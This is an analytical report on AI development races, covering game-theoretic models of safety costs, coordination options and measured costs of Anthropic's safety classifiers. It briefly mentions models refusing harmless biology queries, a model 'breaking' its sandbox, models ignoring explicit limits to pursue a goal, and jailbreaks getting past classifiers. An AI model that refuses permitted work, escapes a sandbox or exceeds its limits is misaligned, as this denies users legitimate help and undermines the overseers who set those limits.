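# How Much Coordination It Takes to Offset Small Safety Costs in AI Races

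## Why a small safety cost can matter in a race

A safety cost is the time, computing power ("compute"), money or product quality that an AI developer gives up to take a safety measure, such as an extra round of testing before release or setting aside compute for research on controlling the system. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what humans want, usually call this cost the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment tax* describes a scale that starts at no tax, where a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unsafe AI and none. A small safety cost is near the bottom of that scale, at a few per cent of compute or a few weeks of delay.

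A developer without competitors could easily absorb a small safety cost. The cost matters more in a race, meaning a competition in which reaching a capability earlier raises a developer's share of the reward. Early developers can patent or hide their discoveries, lock in customers, and secure scarce chips and researchers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes these advantages but warns against taking them for granted. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they do better. If being first brings little advantage in AI, a developer loses little by delaying for safety.

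In his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. Reducing it is technical work, such as favouring algorithms that are easier to align. Paying it can mean persuading individual developers to accept it or, as the EA Forum wiki adds, coordinating so that a group accepts it together. The two responses should help each other, since a smaller tax should need less coordination.

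In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly backed a slower pace on 12 September. What "slow" would require of each company remained open.

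### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep a safety measure or skip it. Keeping it costs *c*, whatever the rival does. A developer that skips it while its rival keeps it takes an advantage *a* from the rival, in customers, investment or position. If either developer skips it, both bear an expected loss *d*, because a serious accident with one company's system also hurts the other. This loss is the chance of the accident times the damage to each developer. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage and both still bear *d*.

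With *c* = 1 and *d* = 5, a developer's payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff | If *a* = 3 | If *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | −*c* | −1 | −1 |
| Skip | Keep | *a* − *d* | −2 | 1 |
| Keep | Skip | −*c* − *a* − *d* | −9 | −12 |
| Skip | Skip | −*d* | −5 | −5 |

Take *a* = 3. A developer that expects its rival to keep the measure gets −1 by keeping it too and −2 by skipping, so it keeps. If it expects the rival to skip, it gets −9 by keeping and −5 by skipping, so it skips. Both keeping and both skipping are therefore equilibria, situations in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both developers prefer the safe outcome, and all either of them needs is enough confidence in the other. (The same pair of outcomes turns up in models that run through time: Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in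 *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that racing and mutual restraint can both be equilibria when the danger is intermediate.)

According to Askell and colleagues, a developer should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected payoff than defecting, given the probability *p* that its rival cooperates. In this game, that means cooperating when *p* > (*a* + *c*)/*d*. With the numbers above, the threshold is 4/5, so a developer must be more than 80% sure that its rival will cooperate before keeping the measure makes sense. That is a high level of trust for competitors, even when they want the same thing. Halving the cost of the measure lowers the threshold to 70%, while halving the advantage lowers it to 50%.

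If *a* rises to 6 and the cost stays at 1, a developer does better by skipping the measure whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps the measure, skipping yields 1 and keeping yields −1. If the rival skips, skipping yields −5 and keeping yields −12. Both developers therefore skip and end at −5, though both would have ended at −1 if they had kept the measure. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The confidence formula now gives 140% as the required probability that the rival keeps the measure, so no amount of assurance would be enough.

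The measure's cost was the same in both games, but the temptation to skip it rose from −1 to 2. This temptation is what a developer gains by skipping the measure while the other keeps it, and it equals *a* + *c* − *d*. Research that cut *c* to zero would still leave a temptation of 1. Developers can drop a measure that costs nothing to run if it delays a release by three weeks and those weeks are worth a great deal. The advantage at stake can therefore matter more than the size of the cost, and a cost of only a few per cent is weak evidence that developers will keep a measure on their own.

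In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as the classic dilemma. The label may be right, but only if *a* + *c* exceeds *d*, which competition alone does not guarantee. It also depends on how much the developers themselves stand to lose from an accident. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, that third parties bear many of the harms, and that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. These conditions reduce the *d* that a profit-seeking company faces, and push an assurance game towards a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues say that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have avoided a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the firm that causes them.

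If *d* falls below *c*, both developers do better by skipping, and only outsiders have cause to object. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, uses a game that starts from that position. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each, while two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, this ranking reverses if the accumulated risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, because two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 times their chance of escaping disaster.

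Real companies can keep part of a safety measure instead of keeping or skipping all of it. They can also drop a measure without realizing that it mattered, or misread what a rival is doing. But they interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

### The first formal model of the race

Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster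 is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* times *e* more to it than a rival's win, where *e* is the level of enmity. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the team cuts safety to that level, or keeps total safety if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both push safety down.

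Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Setting *μ* = 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
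| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk throughout the model. Adding teams nearly always raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. At *μ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is seldom weak.

The modellers were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model, and that for bitter rivals public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge. This is because, when everyone can see the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up, the runner-up can win only by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to *s* = Δ/*e*, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader keeps full safety if its lead is comfortable but almost none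 if its lead is narrow.

Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, while capabilities range over *μ* points, so a large *μ* means that the safety cost is small compared with differences in capability. If *μ* is 100 and two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the overall risk of disaster is only about 1%, but all of that risk comes from close races. If the runner-up is a tenth of a point behind, the leader picks a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, even though full safety would have lowered its score by only one point.

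The model makes three important simplifications: teams choose their safety level once, only the winner's precautions count, and the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added chance to the contest and found that public knowledge of capabilities is then less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost decides the race. The warning about information is therefore best read as applying to close races in which a small lead is nearly decisive.

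### Degrees of coordination

Armstrong and colleagues suggested remedies ranging from building trust and sharing discoveries to agreements and mergers. Developers have five options, from lightest to heaviest, and the two-developer game gives a rough idea of what each can do.

1. Shared information. Developers tell one another which safety measures they take and what those measures cost. In the assurance game this can be enough, if it lifts each side's confidence above 80%. News about safety measures is a different thing from news about capabilities, which may only reveal how close the runner-up is.

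2. Conditional pledges. Each developer announces that it will keep the measure as long as the others do. A pledge of this kind limits the loss from being the only one to keep it, because the developer can stop once it learns that a rival has skipped. Nobody checks, though, and with *a* = 6 each side would still gain by breaking its word.

3. Monitored agreements. The developers write down what each must do and let someone verify it. Early discovery cuts the advantage from cheating, since the rival can respond before it has lost much ground. In the game with *a* = 6, monitoring has to bring the advantage below 4 before mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

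4. Outside enforcement. A government or another body with power over the developers punishes skipping. A penalty above 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 6 back into an assurance game, and a penalty above 7 makes keeping the measure worthwhile whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, one for chemical companies (Responsible Care) and one for nuclear plants (the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations). Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme the more successful, possibly because a federal regulator stands behind it and can impose sanctions.

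5. Joining forces. Developers merge, promise to help whoever is ahead, or share the winnings. OpenAI's charter of 2018 contains a promise of this sort, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level general AI first and to assist it instead. Such arrangements work on the advantage itself. If a developer that skipped had to hand back more than a third of the 6 it took, skipping would no longer pay against a rival that kept the measure.

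## Measuring the safety cost

In the game with two developers, the cost of a safety measure was a single number, *c*, in the same unit as the advantage from skipping it. Real costs come in different units. Filtering a model's answers uses compute, testing takes weeks, and a model that refuses harmless questions loses customers. Comparing these costs with each other, or with what a rival could gain, requires converting them to a common unit.

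A developer pays some safety costs once and others every time someone uses the model. If a measure costs *F* to build and *v* per use, its total cost over *Q* uses is *F* + *vQ*. For a filter, *F* includes the cost of training it and *v* the cost of running it on each conversation. A large developer can spread *F* over more uses, so one-off costs weigh most on small developers. Once a developer has built the measure, it cannot recover *F* by dropping it, so only the running cost gives it a reason to switch the measure off.

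### From compute to time

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, worked out how much time a developer loses by moving compute out of research. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed a developer puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and the other 45% into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. If the developer puts *x* per cent into capability research instead, the period lasts *T* months, where

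2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Lowering *x* from 50 to 49 lengthens the period from 18 months to 18.11, so losing one percentage point of compute adds about 0.11 months, or three and a half days. Halving *x* to 25 lengthens the period to 22.1 months, so losing half its research compute delays the developer by about four months. If the period were inversely proportional to research compute, it would double to 36 months.

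Part of the reason is diminishing returns. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so halving compute reduces the pace to 71%. With a fixed stock of chips, the period would then last 25.5 months. The rest comes from growth in compute, which doubles every six months in the model. A slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

Because of the same growth, an early pause delays a developer less than a late one. Gan's equations imply that a developer that stops capability research for the first month, then resumes at full speed, finishes only 11 days late. A month's pause just before the end delays it by the full month.

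These conversions are only good to an order of magnitude. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the square root and the doubling time are assumptions. The rate also depends on how much of its compute a developer starts with in research. With only 10% there, it would lose about three weeks for each percentage point it gave up, instead of three and a half days.

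Lost revenue can be converted into lost time through its effect on compute. If a developer would have spent every lost dollar on chips, losing 1% of its revenue means 1% less compute, which in Gan's model delays it by less than two days over the whole takeoff period.

Delaying a model's *release* need not delay research, because the researchers can keep working. If a new model would raise weekly revenue by 10%, holding it back for three weeks costs 0.3 weeks' revenue, or about 0.6% of a year's, which is equivalent to about a day of research. The delay may cost far more if a rival takes customers during those three weeks, but that loss counts toward the advantage *a*, not *c*.

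### What safety classifiers cost

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its first set to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but also raised compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on their successor, these drawbacks limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the first set.

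The successor works in two stages. A probe screens every exchange by checking the model's internal activity. It reuses numbers the model has already produced, so it needs almost no extra compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier reads the question and answer together. A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic put the extra compute at about 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%. Protection improved too: testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked across many queries. (The 40-fold cost reduction in the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to the researchers' own intermediate design. Against the first version, the reduction is about 24-fold.)

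*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the original overhead by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude's chat service and counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that each classifier would process. This method leaves out the wages of the people who build the classifiers and any extra waiting time for users. Chats may also be a poor guide to the cost of guarding AI agents, which can work for hours on one task.

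In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference (running a trained model for its users) in some models. He worried that a prisoner's dilemma might lead companies to remove their classifiers to save this money.

Gan's formula converts these percentages into time. The table assumes that serving customers uses 45% of compute and that all the extra compute comes out of research, which slows the developer the most.

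| Classifier cost, as a share of serving costs | Points of total compute | Delay over the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (first version) | 10.7 | 6 weeks |
| 5% (some models) | 2.3 | 8 days |
| 1% (second version) | 0.45 | 1.5 days |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices 20% below those of the version released ten weeks earlier. A customer would hardly notice a 1% overhead next to a price cut of that size.

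### Who pays for wrongful refusals

An average over all traffic can understate the burden of wrongful refusals, because they fall on a few kinds of user, such as biologists. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess harmless biological sequences 37.6% of the time, compared with 6.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku did not refuse any of the toxins either, so its zero rate does not show that it has a better safeguard.

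Small shares of traffic can matter for other reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic restricted the help its new model, Claude Fable 5, would give with developing advanced AI, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could not see the restriction, and after complaints the company apologized and made it visible (Fortune, 2026).

Fable 5 is an example of a developer accepting more false alarms in order to release sooner. When its classifiers detect a risky subject, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of them harmless. Many of those false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

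The company then narrowed the safeguards step by step:

- In August, an update cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional research in subjects such as virology stayed blocked.
- In September, Fable 5.1 brought about 60% fewer interruptions per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company achieved part of this by allowing searches for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked.
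- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported Anthropic's view that the safeguards were as strong as before.

Anthropic measured all of these improvements itself, and because it used different subjects and units, they cannot be multiplied into one overall figure. The safety cost can also rise. In late June the company added a classifier to block a newly reported jailbreak, and the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

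The effect of safeguards on product quality is easiest to see where Anthropic offers one model with two levels of them. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, so Fable's stricter safeguards lowered its score by about five points.

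Fable 5 had scored 42.0% on the same test twelve weeks earlier, so Fable's score was rising by a little over one point a week. At that rate, the five points lost to the safeguards set the product back by between four and five weeks. The true figure could be higher, because looser safeguards may account for some of Fable's improvement. A single coding benchmark is also a poor measure of the effect on customers whose work never triggers a classifier.

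Results from outside tests varied much more. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a benchmark for agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to the older model, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of all tasks.

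Lower quality reduces revenue when it causes customers to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. This is one founder's account, and it includes no estimate of the loss. A better measure would compare the share of customers who leave among those who encounter the safeguards and those who don't.

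### Testing and compliance

The relevant cost of pre-release testing is the number of days it delays the launch. Testing that runs alongside other preparations costs money but doesn't delay the launch. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty, in which people try to break a system for a reward, that involved more than 1,000 hours of work. With enough participants, that work could fit into a few days.

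The release dates give a rough upper limit on the safety cost. Anthropic gave its first model of this class to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, and released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. General customers therefore waited about two months while the company strengthened its safeguards. It could still sell to the selected group and continue its research, so the wait set it back by less than two months. In the last month, Anthropic also made a one-off transfer of staff from other teams to double the number working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

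Anthropic could also have refined the classifier before launching Fable 5, but it said this would have delayed general release by "weeks or months". It instead launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which made the product worse for biologists.

Testers' time is cheap by comparison. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking the second-version classifiers would cost about $500,000, excluding rewards, compute and the staff who fix what the testers find. That is a small sum for a leading developer, though perhaps not for a start-up. It is harder to know whether a test is long enough to find anything. In a brief initial test of Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general jailbreak, which more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had not produced.

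Legal duties in the United States have so far added mostly paperwork. According to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. The cost of complying is mainly per company or per model and does not grow with use. Both laws exempt smaller companies, which a fixed cost would burden most.

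Converting compliance costs into lost research time shows how large they would have to be to affect a race. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would have to spend $100 million a year on compliance to lose two days of research over the takeoff period. A rule that made it wait for an official's approval could delay its research by more than two days in a single week.

The European Union's AI Act affects the product itself. It led Anthropic to add an invisible watermark to Claude's text, a statistical pattern that helps identify AI writing. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, but this doesn't account for the cost of building the detection service the Act also requires or of meeting the Act's other duties.

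### Measures that pay for themselves

Customers want some safety measures. Companies that let an AI agent read their email need it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in messages. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside test of such attacks. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit limits while pursuing a user's goal. A developer has commercial reasons to make both improvements, whatever its rivals do.

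*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the safety tax in a formal model. The safety a developer achieves depends on the compute it spends on safety and on the performance *p* of its system, through a factor *p*^(−*θ*). If *θ* is positive, a better system is harder to make safe, and a higher *θ* means a higher safety tax. If *θ* is zero or negative, the tax disappears. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often.

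Weak safeguards can be expensive too. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June, three days after the model's release, it restricted foreigners' access. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said the technique revealed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, but the company still lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best model.

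### The case that adequate safety takes years

All the measured costs come from existing safeguards, most of which are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Nobody can measure the overhead of techniques that haven't been invented yet. If controlling AI systems far more capable than today's requires new science, the main safety cost will be the time needed to develop it.

Gan's model quantifies this view. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. A year of learning cuts the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs) at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. In the scenario behind the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A one-month delay would reduce that to about 73%, and a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%. The pace that best serves the developers as a group would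 stretch the period from 18 months to 69.

These figures show what the view implies, but they are weak evidence for it. The 75% and the 40% are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan set the speed of safety learning to match them. If researchers learned nothing about safety from the extra time, slowing down would increase the risk in the same model, because a longer takeoff would only prolong exposure to danger.

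A modest safety cost today could also grow. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, if safety and performance each rise with the square root of compute, doubling performance takes four times the compute. At *θ* = 1, keeping the system equally safe also takes four times the safety compute, so the share of compute used for safety stays the same. At *θ* = 2, it takes sixteen times as much, so a developer that used a tenth as much compute for safety as for performance would then have to use four-tenths as much. Jensen and colleagues point out that researchers know far less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

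Other industries accept long delays. According to Amodei, a typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. He would rather regulate AI like aviation, with mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models. In November 2026, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He has also warned that overly prescriptive rules can waste a lot of time on tests that do not improve safety.

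There is good evidence that costs are modest for safeguards against misuse, which a developer can run and measure directly. This evidence does not extend to keeping control of much more capable systems. An agreement to run classifiers and outside tests can therefore be worth a delay of days or weeks, even if solving the control problem turns out to take years.

In the table below, a cost is negligible if it is at most a few days or has no noticeable effect on the product, modest if it is about a week to two months, and large if it is longer than that.

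| Size | Measure | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Second-version classifiers | 1% of serving costs, or 1.5 days | Anthropic's overhead, Gan's formula |
| Negligible | Watermarking text | No practical effect on quality | Anthropic |
| Negligible | 1,700 hours of attacks by testers | About $500,000 | Assumed rate of $300 an hour |
| Modest | Classifiers against biological weapons, in some models | 5% of serving costs, or 8 days | Amodei's overhead, Gan's formula |
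| Modest | Fable 5.1's safeguards | Five points on a coding test, or 4–5 weeks | Anthropic's scores |
| Modest | First-version classifiers | 23.7% of serving costs, or 6 weeks | Anthropic's overhead, Gan's formula |
| Modest | Restricted release before general release | Up to 2 months for general customers | Anthropic's release dates |
| Large | Pause while safety research catches up | 12 months | Scenario used by Gan |
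| Large | Pace that best serves developers as a group | 51 extra months | Gan |
| Large | Approval on the pattern of drug regulation | 7–8 years | Amodei's figure for drugs |

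## Working out how much a developer gains by skipping the measure

Losing eight days to a safety measure matters in a race only if the delay changes who gets the customers and the investment. Nobody has measured how much a head start in AI is worth. But Gan's model of the takeoff period includes a contest between developers, and its formulas convert a delay in days into a share of what the company expects to be worth.

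### A contest with a shared danger

In the model, each of *N* developers chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, and that share determines the date *T* on which it finishes the takeoff period. A developer that finishes without a catastrophe is worth *B*. One of them also wins a prize, Π, which represents commercial leadership. A developer's stake, its expected worth at the end if no catastrophe occurs, is therefore *B* + *p*Π, where *p* is its chance of winning the prize.

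That chance depends on the arrival dates through what economists call a logit contest. For developer 1,

*p*₁ = e^(−*κT*₁) / (e^(−*κT*₁) + e^(−*κT*₂) + … + e^(−*κT*ₙ))

where *n* stands for the last of the *N* developers. The number *κ* is the contest sensitivity. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^*κ*, and only the gaps between dates matter, so if everyone arrives a month earlier, nobody's chances change. Gan uses *κ* = 0.075 per month. At that value a month's lead improves the odds by about 8%, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. With three developers, one that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of one in three.

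At *κ* = 0 the prize is awarded at random, regardless of speed. At very high values the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Values in between describe a market where being first helps but customers can still switch to a better product later.

The danger is common to all of them. Every developer's research adds to the hazard, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out everybody's stake. If *H* is the total hazard a developer would accumulate along its chosen path, its payoff is

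e^(−(*H*₁ + … + *H*ₙ)/*N*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second discounts the payoff for the time it takes to arrive, at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month (3% a year). The third is the stake. Dividing by *N* makes three developers moving at the same pace exactly as dangerous together as one developer at that pace. This is a convenient assumption, and Gan does not present it as a finding about physical risk.

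The payoff leaves out revenue earned during the race, so a safety measure affects it only by delaying research. Losing customers over wrongful refusals would be an additional loss, not counted here. The payoff also leaves out the effects of a catastrophe on people who own no part of these companies.

### What a month's lead is worth

Suppose one of three evenly matched developers arrives a month early while its rivals keep to their dates. It receives its stake a month sooner, which is worth *r*, or 0.25%.

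Skipping the measure also makes the developer more likely to win. In a logit contest, the chance of winning rises by *κp*(1 − *p*) for each month gained, which here is 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. The value of that increase depends on the size of the prize, which Gan assumes is half of the whole industry's value at the end (*π* = 0.5). With three developers, that makes the prize worth 3*B*. Each developer's stake is then 2*B*, made up of the *B* it gets in any case and a one-in-three chance of 3*B*, which is worth another *B* on average. The extra 1.67 points are therefore worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of the stake.

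In general, the private gain per month saved is

*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

and with these values it comes to 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% of the stake. Ten-elevenths of that comes out of the rivals' pockets, because the prize stays the same size however early anyone arrives. If all three developers arrived a month early, each would gain only the 0.25%.

### The hurdle for slowing down

Against this gain stands the added danger. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. (It is measured in hazard, and a fall of 0.01 counts as 1%. Near a small hazard that is about one percentage point of catastrophe probability, and less when the hazard is already large.)

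When one developer out of three delays by a month, the other two carry on, and the industry's hazard falls by only *V*/3. The developer accepts the delay if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%. Multiplying both sides by three gives the racing hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer equally, all three delay together. The hazard falls by the whole of *V*, nobody's odds of winning change, and the only cost is the discounting. The hurdle is then *r*, or 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

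In this model, coordination can help only with measures that fall between those two thresholds. For example, a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 5% would bring the group a benefit twenty times as large as the harm from the delay, but each developer acting alone would refuse it.

The hurdle is higher because speed helps a developer take the prize from rivals, and because each developer ignores the harm that its own hazard does to the others. The table shows the model's results when one or both of these factors are absent.

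| Situation | Hurdle per month | Compute in research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

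(Gan does not give the 37-month figure, which follows from the conversion between compute and time.) Either change alone would remove most of the danger because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard behaves as though every private reward for speed were three times as large. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. Because the result depends on the order, the 91% is not "the share of AI risk caused by competition".

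### How far to trust these numbers

Gan rightly calls the calibration illustrative. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity, *κ*, that makes 50% the equilibrium, rather than estimating *κ* from a market. This procedure determines only the product of *κ* and *π*, so a prize twice as important in a contest half as sensitive would fit equally well.

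The results also depend heavily on *κ*. If the contest were half as sensitive, the three developers would put about 8% of compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%.

Many readers will reject the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, so Gan refitted the model to 25%. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, which is 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. The gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44% of that gap, down from 65%.

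With the refitted values, a developer's private gain per month is only about 0.6% of its stake. A head start is worth less in this safer world because of how the model is fitted. If developers hold themselves to 50% even when there is little to fear, the benefit of speed must be small. The implied *κ* is about 0.01, so a whole year's lead improves the odds by only 12%. For someone who thinks that catastrophe is unlikely and also that a head start is very valuable, it is better to keep the 2.75% and expect developers to go as fast as they can. Below a catastrophe probability of about 12%, no positive *κ* fits, because impatience and the ignored harm to others are enough to push developers past 50%.

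### A measure that takes 2.5% of compute

Gan does not price an individual safety measure. The following example is a separate calculation from Gan's formulas and baseline values.

Take a measure that moves 2.5 percentage points of a developer's total compute out of capability research, from 50% to 47.5%. This is slightly more than the cost of the heavier classifiers that Amodei described. At about 0.11 months per point, it delays arrival by 0.28 months, or eight to nine days. If the two rivals skip the measure, the developer that keeps it loses

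0.28 × 2.75% = 0.77% of its stake.

The developer's chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 32.9%. For a company that expects to be worth $500 billion, 0.77% is nearly $4 billion.

For a measure that delays arrival by three months, the same multiplication gives a loss of 8.25%. The logit formula is slightly nonlinear over a gap of that length, so the exact loss is 7.9%, or about 8%.

These figures don't count the benefit of keeping the measure, which slows the developer's own research and so makes a catastrophe less likely. At 50% research, the value of a month is 8.25%, so a month's delay by one of three developers lowers the hazard by 2.75%. A delay of 0.28 months lowers it by about 0.77%, which cancels the loss. In the two-developer game, *a* + *c* and *d* are both 0.77%, so the temptation *a* + *c* − *d* is roughly zero.

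This follows from assuming that the race is in equilibrium, so it isn't evidence about real companies. A developer at its preferred pace has sped up until the last day gained is worth exactly as much as the danger that day adds, so slowing down slightly loses it almost nothing. If real developers are running faster than their own interests justify, a small measure would leave them better off. If something such as a chip shortage holds them below their preferred pace, the value of the lost time and the reduction in danger no longer cancel, and the measure causes them a real loss.

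The calculation also includes delay as the measure's only benefit. If the measure itself makes a catastrophe less likely, *d* is larger than 0.77%, and a developer does better to keep the measure even if no other developer does.

### Why small restraints are easier to share

If all three developers keep the measure, their relative positions stay the same, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Each loses 0.07% by arriving later, but each also benefits from the other two keeping it too, and the hazard falls by about 2.3%. Every developer's expected payoff therefore rises by about 2.2%.

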